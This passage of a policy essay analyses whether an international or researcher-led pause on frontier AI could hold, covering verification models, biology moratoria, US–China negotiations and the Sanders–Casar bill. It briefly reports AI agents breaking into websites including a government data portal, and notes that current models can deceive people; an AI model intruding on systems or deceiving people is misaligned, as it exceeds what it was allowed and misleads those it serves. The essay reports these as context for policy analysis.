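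Arms control treaties have sometimes dealt with this kind of difficulty by excluding activities that are hard to verify. In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, Washington and Moscow argued over how many inspections to allow. According to War on the Rocks, each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, not a technical finding. The treaty they signed in 1963 excluded underground tests, which required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could similarly cover large training runs and exclude small experiments, but it would probably not last as long as the 1963 treaty, because research would keep making training cheaper.

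### How quickly would a country have to detect cheating?

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, turns the political judgement about uncertainty into a calculation. In its scenario, two countries agree to a 36-month pause when one is six months ahead. Both continue safety research and keep adding chips, but neither improves its AI. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and restart its own before the follower reaches the level at which the leader paused.

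The follower's capability grows at this rate:

dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × p + δ × G

The first part of the sum is the follower's own research, and the second is knowledge that spreads from the leader, for instance through published papers or leaks. The notation here is slightly simpler than Gan's.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| F | Leader's capability, where 0 means AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 means AI that surpasses human scientists in every field | 0 throughout the pause |
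| B | Follower's capability on the same scale | −0.058 at the start |
| G | The gap between them, F − B | 0.058 at the start |
| t | Months since the pause began | From 0 to 36 |
| dB/dt | Follower's gain in capability per month | Calculated |
| a | Speed of the follower's own research at month 0, if it had AI of capability 0 | 0.0016 per month |
| e | The mathematical constant used for continuous growth | About 2.718 |
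| γ | Monthly growth rate of research capacity | 0.058, so capacity doubles in a year |
| p | Productivity of research with the follower's current AI, compared with AI of capability 0 | 0.87 at the start, 1 on catching up |
| δ | Share of the gap that spreading knowledge closes each month | 10.6% |

In the model, compute doubles every six months, but research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles its speed. Research capacity therefore doubles every year, even while both countries obey the agreement. A follower that starts cheating later has the same amount of research left to do, but more chips to do it with.

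A simplified calculation with illustrative numbers shows how waiting to cheat shortens the time the follower needs to catch up. If the follower's research speed, r, stayed constant once it began cheating, it would catch up in ln(1 + δG/r)/δ months, where G is the gap, δ is the share of it that spreading knowledge closes each month, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose δ is 10% and spreading knowledge initially contributes five times as much as the follower's own research, so δG/r is 5. Catching up then takes ln(6)/0.1, or about 18 months. If the follower waits two years and r quadruples in that time, δG/r falls to 1.25 and catching up takes ln(2.25)/0.1, or about eight months, even though the gap is the same size.

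In Gan's full model, the follower also speeds up as it closes the gap. It needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, 8.61 months if it waits a year and 5.74 months if it waits two. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each country's payoff, in arbitrary units, depends on what both of them do:

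- C = 2.5 if both comply;
- T = 3.2 if it cheats and the other country does not respond;
- R = 1.0 if both race;
- S = 0.6 if it stays paused while the other country advances.

Because R is higher than S, a country that discovers cheating would rather restart than wait, which makes its threat to do so credible.

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times per month that it would expose a cheat. Let w be the response window, which is the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting. The chance of discovering a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Compliance pays at least as well as cheating when:

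m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

The quantity ξ measures the temptation to cheat. Monitoring costs each country η = 27 per unit of m, and neither will pay more than it gains by avoiding a race, which is C − R = 1.5. They will therefore accept m of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Combining the two limits gives a minimum response window of 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

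| Month when cheating begins | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burdens would outweigh the agreement's benefits to either country. The visible gap between the two countries would still be the same as on the first day.

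The direction of this result is more reliable than the date. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration, and the model assumes that every discovery is true and public, whereas real sensors produce false alarms. The standard of deterrence is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of escaping discovery until it was too late. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take m = ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, more than three times the most either country would be willing to fund. Governments that feared an irreversible disaster would probably want the stricter standard.

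In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. A shrinking window matters less if a temporary lead has little military or political value.

Greater fear of AI does not necessarily make the agreement stronger. In the scenario behind the model, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, the leader would at first tolerate cheating rather than restart the race, so its threat to restart it would not be credible. The threat would become credible after 6.1 months of safety research, but the agreement would hold only until month 10.4.

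### Terms that would lengthen the clock

Cheaper monitoring helps a great deal. Halving its cost keeps the example agreement going until month 31.8, when the scheduled restart is too close for a cheat to catch up first. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from ever starting. Countries would also benefit from preparing their response in advance, since a two-month delay in restarting makes the agreement end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

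An agreement could require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which extends the example to month 25.5. Negotiators could also set a shorter deadline each year for detecting violations, or schedule an earlier restart.

Slower growth in compute would address the cause directly. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. Halting the production of training chips, as in the hardwired pause, should make it last longer. The agreement would still weaken over time if researchers kept finding better algorithms, because those also let a secret project advance faster with the chips it has. Better security at the leading laboratories would also help, since halving the rate at which knowledge spreads lengthens the follower's initial catch-up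 time from 12 months to 14.9.

Near-equal rivals have much less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could not sustain an agreement even on the first day at the original cost, but they could at half that cost. Whether close rivals can start a pause at all may therefore depend on developing cheaper verification.

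## What happened when biologists paused their own research?

Biologists have paused parts of their own research several times since 1974. Most of these pauses seem to have held, even though no inspectors checked the laboratories. They are the closest precedents for a pause that AI researchers might start themselves, although the biologists gave up much less than a frontier AI company would.

### Gene splicing, 1974–1975

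In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals to DNA from E. coli, a common gut bacterium. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into living bacteria. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written for people working on AI risk, reports that Berg dropped the experiment after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns.

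A year later a new technique made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms, so one laboratory's caution was no longer enough. On July 26, 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to put off certain experiments, such as those that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science. That can only be true of scientists who worked in the open, because the moratorium did not stop gene splicing in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

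The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, joined by lawyers, officials and reporters, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They ended the moratorium and agreed on four levels of precaution for experiments of increasing risk, plus a class of experiments that nobody should do yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants in 1976, and companies followed them voluntarily.

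Participants at the meeting disagreed more than its reputation suggests. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind, and he voted against the final document. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that participants began to set rules only after the lawyers mentioned liability.

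The feared danger turned out to be close to nil. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counted hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop and agree on rules, but not that the rules would have contained a real threat. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month and precautions that halve the chance. The precautions halve the problem if the organism causes a stomach ache, but only delay the catastrophe by about a month if it destroys civilisation.

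### Bird flu and the American funding pause

The next pause came after the most controversial experiments had already been done. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on work to make the virus more transmissible.

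The signatories extended the pause, which lasted just over a year. Compliance depended on them keeping their word. In January 2013 they declared the pause over in countries that had settled their rules, while US-funded researchers waited for a new US review system. The two disputed papers were published during the pause, so the signatories lost a year of follow-up work but kept their results and the credit for them.

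The White House ordered the next pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It halted new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The NIH director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of them had received exceptions. The government only asked privately funded scientists to join the pause.

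The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it. Flu experiments by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories were among the first to pass. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh quotes Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological security at King's College London, recalling a burst of publications as soon as the pause ended. It seemed to her that work had continued in the background. The exceptions to the pause could explain some of those papers, so the burst does not prove that anyone cheated, but a funder that sees only its own grants could hardly tell permitted work from violations. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research* that the government has since replaced the review system as well.

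### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so any resulting child can pass the change on. In 2015 a group that included Berg and his fellow Asilomar organiser David Baltimore strongly discouraged anyone from trying it in patients. The view that it was too early was widely shared, but no international body could enforce it.

In November 2018, at an international summit on gene editing, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. He had altered embryos for seven couples, according to BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*. A few foreign scientists had known of the plan, but most of the field learned of it too late to prevent it. The Chinese state imprisoned He for three years and gave two colleagues lesser sentences. He is now free and doing gene editing research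 again, without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025).

In March 2019 leading scientists called for a formal moratorium in which countries would voluntarily commit not to approve any clinical use until certain conditions were met, though each country would remain free to make its own decision in the end. On May 27, 2025, three organisations representing scientists, patients and biotechnology companies asked for a ten-year global halt (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). ISCT (2025), one of the three, explained that they had no evidence that the technique was safe, saw few uses for it while other therapies were advancing quickly, and found no ethical consensus.

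Industry groups rarely ask for a halt in their own field. But these companies mostly develop treatments for people already born, so they would lose little by giving up embryo editing and could lose a lot from another scandal. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* pointed out that their statement has no legal force. The three groups repeated it within six months because other companies were trying to make heritable editing seem normal, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

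### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth almost always uses left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA. In theory, the internal chemistry of a bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms would work normally. But immune systems, predators and viruses mostly recognise molecules by shape, so they might fail to stop it. Nobody has made such an organism, and most experts think it is 10 to 30 years away.

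At a workshop in February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists picked building mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation to fund. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The foundation then awarded about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, and Chinese and European funders supported related work.

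Meanwhile, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, was studying what might go wrong. In February 2022 he took the problem to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't find one, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he asked. Adamala and Glass were eventually persuaded, and on December 12, 2024, they were among 38 scientists who published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

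Some of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror life had stopped. No inspector has confirmed this. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect few reliable early warning signs and think some scientists may pursue mirror life anyway.

Formal rules have come more slowly. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) found that several American funders were refusing to pay for work toward mirror life, but that the major scientific bodies had not issued a moratorium. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board urged governments to set up safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*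 (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but a complete halt would need further legislation. Scientists who co-hosted a meeting on the subject in Singapore in September concluded in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that privately funded work still escapes many of the restrictions.

Some scientists doubt the danger. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, expects natural organisms to outcompete mirror ones for food. David Perrin of the University of British Columbia points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and he expects several common antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria. Experiments with mirror molecules could safely settle some of these questions, but testing how a mirror bacterium would spread would require making one.

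A more practical dispute concerns the mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has spent a decade working towards one, because it could make new drugs more efficiently than chemical methods. Adamala would stop research short of building one, and Glass thinks success would bring mirror life much closer.

### Which conditions made restraint hold?

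| Case | Who had to stop | Commercial value | How a breach could come to light | Substitutes | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | A small research field | Early hopes, no products | Publications and colleagues | Experiments outside the halt | Leaders mostly in favour, some strongly against |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | A few dozen specialists | Low | Publications and colleagues | Other flu research | Divided over risks and benefits |
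| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Teams with US funding | Low | Grant records, which miss private work | Other ways to study viruses | Divided |
| Heritable editing | Any capable clinic or laboratory | Growing | Often only after a birth | Embryo testing, treatment after birth | Broad on safety, weak on ethics |
| Mirror life | A few specialised teams, more in future | None yet for organisms, real for molecules | Few early signs | Making mirror molecules chemically | Broad on organisms, weak on ribosomes |
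| Frontier AI | A few companies, tens of thousands of skilled people | Enormous | Large runs are visible, small-scale research is not | Existing models and specialised tools | Deeply divided |

Frontier AI does fairly well on two of these features. Only a handful of companies can carry out the largest training runs, whereas a single laboratory broke the norm on embryo editing. A data centre with 100,000 chips is also much easier to notice than an altered embryo.

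Expert agreement seems to matter less than one might expect. Nobel laureates argued on both sides at Asilomar, yet the moratorium that preceded the meeting had held. The consensus against editing embryos for pregnancy was much stronger in 2018, but He Jiankui went ahead anyway. Agreement among most scientists does little to stop research that one dissenter can get funded and carry out alone.

Control over the work probably mattered more. Berg, Fouchier and Adamala ran their own laboratories, so they could stop the experiments themselves. They also depended on a small number of funders and journals, which Lentzos calls the real levers of scientific careers. A frontier AI researcher is usually an employee, and the company can give the project to someone else. The company's money comes from investors and customers who have not asked for a pause.

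The halts also required little sacrifice. The gene-splicing moratorium covered a few kinds of experiment. The scientists expected to resume within months under rules they had helped to write, and they wanted to head off legislation. Neither that moratorium nor the 2012 pause provides much evidence about whether people would stop for decades, as the draft AI agreement might require.

Biologists agreed to a short pause despite some prospect of profit. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the moratorium, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes from the start. But the products were years away. Berg himself doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar approach would work for newer controversies, partly because economic self-interest had become so common in them.

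Low stakes also help explain why the biologists managed with so little monitoring. As in Li Gan's model, the need for monitoring rises with the temptation to cheat. A flu researcher who broke the 2012 pause could have gained a paper but would have risked their career. A company or government that secretly broke an AI pause might hope for a lasting lead over its rivals, so the biologists' pauses are poor evidence that trust would be enough to sustain one on AI.

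### Could AI researchers follow the mirror-life example?

Mirror life is an appealing model because the people who stopped were the ones who had wanted to build it. They took an outsider's warning seriously, invited specialists from other fields to prove it wrong, and gave up the goal when nobody could. They also acted before the organism existed, since the first mistake might be irreversible. Many AI researchers have the same fear about superintelligence. Much like the mirror-life recommendation, the 2025 statement on superintelligence opposes building it without good evidence that it would be safe.

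*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* draws on the mirror life example to propose a conditional pledge. Each signatory would promise to stop advancing AI for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier laboratory also signed. The plan would start with a survey to find which values of N and K researchers might accept. The initial list of laboratories is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Participants could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

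A website would verify where signers worked. Until the pledge took effect, it would keep their names secret and publish only a running total for each laboratory, without naming the laboratory. This would remove much of the risk of signing first that comes with an ordinary open letter. A high total might influence governments even if it never reached the threshold.

However, no one has solved the problem of verifying someone's job without alerting the employer. People who walked out could be fired, and foreign staff on common US work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse than losing a job. Since every laboratory has to reach N, a single laboratory where people are afraid to sign could block the whole pledge, but leaving out the Chinese laboratories might put off researchers in the West. The companies would also keep their chips and models,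 and the more research those models can do, the less a walkout would slow the companies down.

The nearest equivalents of Berg and Adamala are therefore the people who run AI laboratories. Hunt cited Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause, but that is a much smaller step than closing a project on his own authority.

The most serious objection is that scientists stopped mirror life before anyone had profited from it. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the technical report, told BBC Science Focus in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful. Biologists could therefore give up the bacteria and keep nearly everything of value. AI developers can't separate benefits from danger as neatly, because the abilities that make a frontier model useful to paying customers also help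 it design a more dangerous successor. The American mirror-cell grants were also tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing clusters this year.

The restraint on mirror life itself has not yet been tested by the prospect of profit. Glass can imagine a future drug company insisting that its mirror organisms are safely contained. The argument over ribosomes already shows that scientists agree less as the proposed limit on research gets closer to work with medical value.

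This objection is very strong against a halt to all frontier AI and somewhat weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which nobody sells yet. But Oehm also warns against drawing a line just before the final bad outcome, because even a small violation would then put everyone at risk. A line drawn well short of that outcome would rule out AI models that companies are already spending heavily to build and expect to sell.

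## Why has no government agreed to stop?

Unlike a group of worried researchers, a government can order every company on its territory to stop. But the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, each fear that the other would continue. How hard that problem is to solve depends on what each government believes about the dangers of AI and the value of being ahead.

### Two rivals and two choices

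Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to stop frontier AI development or race. If both stop, each scores 0. A state that races alone gains 10 from its lead, and the one left behind loses 10. If both race, neither gets a lead, but each gains 2 from better technology. Racing also carries a chance, r, of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. For simplicity, r is the same whether one state races or both do, since AI that escaped control in one country would probably harm the other too. The numbers are illustrative.

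| Choices | Payoff to A | If r = 1% | If r = 5% | If r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B stops | 10 − 100r | 9 | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | 2 − 100r | 1 | −3 | −18 |
| A stops, B races | −10 − 100r | −11 | −15 | −30 |

B's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped. At a risk of 1%, both states do better by racing than by stopping, so they have nothing to negotiate.

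At 5%, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had stopped. If B stops, A scores 5 by racing and 0 by stopping. If B races, A loses 3 by racing and 15 by stopping. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and lose 3.

At a 20% risk, they face a coordination problem. Racing alone now leaves A worse off by 10, so A would stop if it expected B to stop. If A expected B to race, it would still race, because stopping would put it behind without reducing the danger. With these payoffs, they face a prisoner's dilemma at risks between 2% and 10% and a coordination problem above 10%.

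The two situations call for different agreements. In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that B has stopped is not enough, because A would still gain by cheating. The agreement also needs a penalty, such as the threat to restart in Li Gan's model, whose payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma too. In a coordination problem, A only needs enough confidence in B. If A thinks B will stop with probability s, stopping gives A an average of −(1 − s)(10 + 100r), and racing gives it 2 + 8s − 100r. Stopping is better when:

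s > 12/(2 + 100r)

If the risk is 20%, A would have to be about 55% sure that B will stop. If the risk is 50%, A would need to be only 23% sure. Good verification helps in both cases because it exposes cheats and gives honest parties more confidence.

### The beliefs that matter

Many people who work on AI think the risk is high enough to create a coordination problem. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is at or above that level. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead safety research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Trump seems to think the risk is far lower. In November he called AI "almost completely good", with some "bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

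The more a state values being ahead, the less willing it is to stop. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," using the word to mean AI in general. If racing alone were worth 40 instead of 10, a state would have to put the risk above 40% before it preferred to stop alongside its rival. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may well raise their estimates of both the risk and the value of being ahead, so more impressive AI does not automatically make a halt more attractive.

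A halt would also preserve the American lead, which would benefit the United States and disadvantage China. If that made a joint halt worth 3 to the United States and −3 to China, the United States would prefer it to racing alone at any risk above 7%, but China would prefer it only above 13%. A workable treaty might therefore have to offer China something in return.

Both sides need to be worried, and each has to know that the other is worried. If A puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 5%, B will race whatever A does. A can predict this, so it races too, even though it expects to lose 18.

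A second racer could add to the danger, for example because competition makes both sides careless. If it adds more than 12 percentage points of risk, a state would rather stay stopped than join a race already under way, so a bolder rival could race without fearing a response. Gan similarly finds that great fear of AI can weaken an agreement.

Company leaders often say they face a coordination problem. In February 2026 Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Demis Hassabis had taken a similar position the month before. Such statements are weak evidence that they would slow down, because anyone in a prisoner's dilemma would like rivals to stop and loses nothing by promising to follow. Accepting inspections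 before anyone else did would be more convincing.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but neither has offered to slow down.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes two AI measures from the September summit: a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a communication channel for serious incidents. The White House did not explain what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the channel on each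 side.

The channel could still be useful. OpenAI has admitted that its autonomous agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents did the same to Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A hotline would let Washington explain, though Beijing might not believe the explanation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

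Expectations for November were modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the September summit, hoped that the two countries would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. They met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and three things came out of the talks:

- The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.
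- Bessent announced the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.
- Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

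The promise of guardrails is a real change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win. But none of the three results limits training, so a country can keep a human in charge of its missiles and answer a hotline while building more capable models as fast as it can.

In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers are already using (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the administration's view, slowing down would therefore be a safety risk.

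China has not offered to slow down either. At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These requests concern how people use and supervise AI and set no limit on its capability. On November 16, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, so Chinese officials could easily see an American request to slow down as another attempt to hold them back.

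Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. AI talks will therefore have to compete for their attention with disputes over chips and rare minerals, in which each side can quickly punish the other.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

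The most ambitious proposal before a national legislature is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. When Bernie Sanders announced it on September 3, he became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders introduced it in the Senate on September 23, and Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day.

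Other advanced development would have to pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would cover AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the head of the department would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market.

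That threshold is ten times the cap in the draft international agreement. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would exceed it twelvefold, but the biological model Evo 2 would fall below it. The pause has no fixed end date, and a hostile Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the department's staff.

The definition of superintelligence has changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Today's best models arguably meet that test. The House version is narrower and covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. Both also cover any system that could disempower humanity.

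The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" characteristics. According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, or provide uplift in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they already have. Current models can already deceive people, so under a strict reading the bill could outlaw products that millions of people use. Regulators would need to decide how much deception or uplift would trigger the ban.

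People who recklessly broke some of the rules could face 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the sponsors' summary adds a "corporate death penalty", which would force an offending company to dissolve. These penalties would probably deter most American companies, but none would bind a Chinese laboratory. The bill would require the new department to seek international agreements with the State Department's help, and the summary also mentions export controls.

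The pause would nevertheless start in the United States without waiting for China. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to this. In the payoff table, it would put the United States in the bottom row unless China followed. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that Trump could do the same with Xi (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). But Reagan did not disarm before negotiating that treaty.

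Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach".

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Both versions are in committee and will expire when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda from the first day. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus among lawmakers. The leading ideas are safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports and "kill switches", all of which would let development continue. Trump could also veto a pause, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers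 to override him.

### How quickly does the United Nations act?

At the UN in September, Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries asked for common standards and verification, while Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Even fairly mild international oversight therefore lacks American support.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, illustrate how long a UN process can take. After 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed on November 21 to start drafting rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

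A similar delay would make the compute limits described earlier useless. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, it would fall about 1.6-million-fold in 13 years. Sixteen H100 chips could then do in about an hour what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The trend may not last that long, but a treaty on AI training would have to come much sooner.

Autonomous weapons are probably a pessimistic comparison, though. The Geneva talks needed agreement among many countries, and several military powers did not want to commit themselves. The United States and China could start an AI pause between themselves and bring in other countries later, much as the draft agreement proposes. Trump and Xi promised joint guardrails less than two months after agreeing on a hotline. A binding treaty with inspectors would take much longer, but leaders who wanted one would not have to wait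 for the UN.

### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run with the University of Chicago. 64% chose "too fast" and only 8% chose "too slow". Majorities of both parties chose "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

About eight in ten adults in the poll also said the government should give high importance to keeping AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Trump's emphasis on winning therefore seems not to match most voters' priorities.

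Public support for a halt depends on how pollsters word the question. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% backed the Sanders–Casar proposal, including 63% of Republicans. A Future of Life Institute poll also found majority support for an immediate pause. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

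These results may be compatible. Many people probably think of a temporary pause with a clear purpose as a form of slowing down. Respondents may also favor whatever sounds safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that in June voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%, and chose standards over every other option offered. A politician could satisfy most of these voters by supporting mandatory standards, without stopping AI development.

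Competition with China doesn't seem to change many American voters' minds about AI rules. In an April survey, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Distrust of China's government is a bigger obstacle to an agreement. An older poll by America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not expect China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. A president who signed one would have to persuade the public that inspectors could detect violations.

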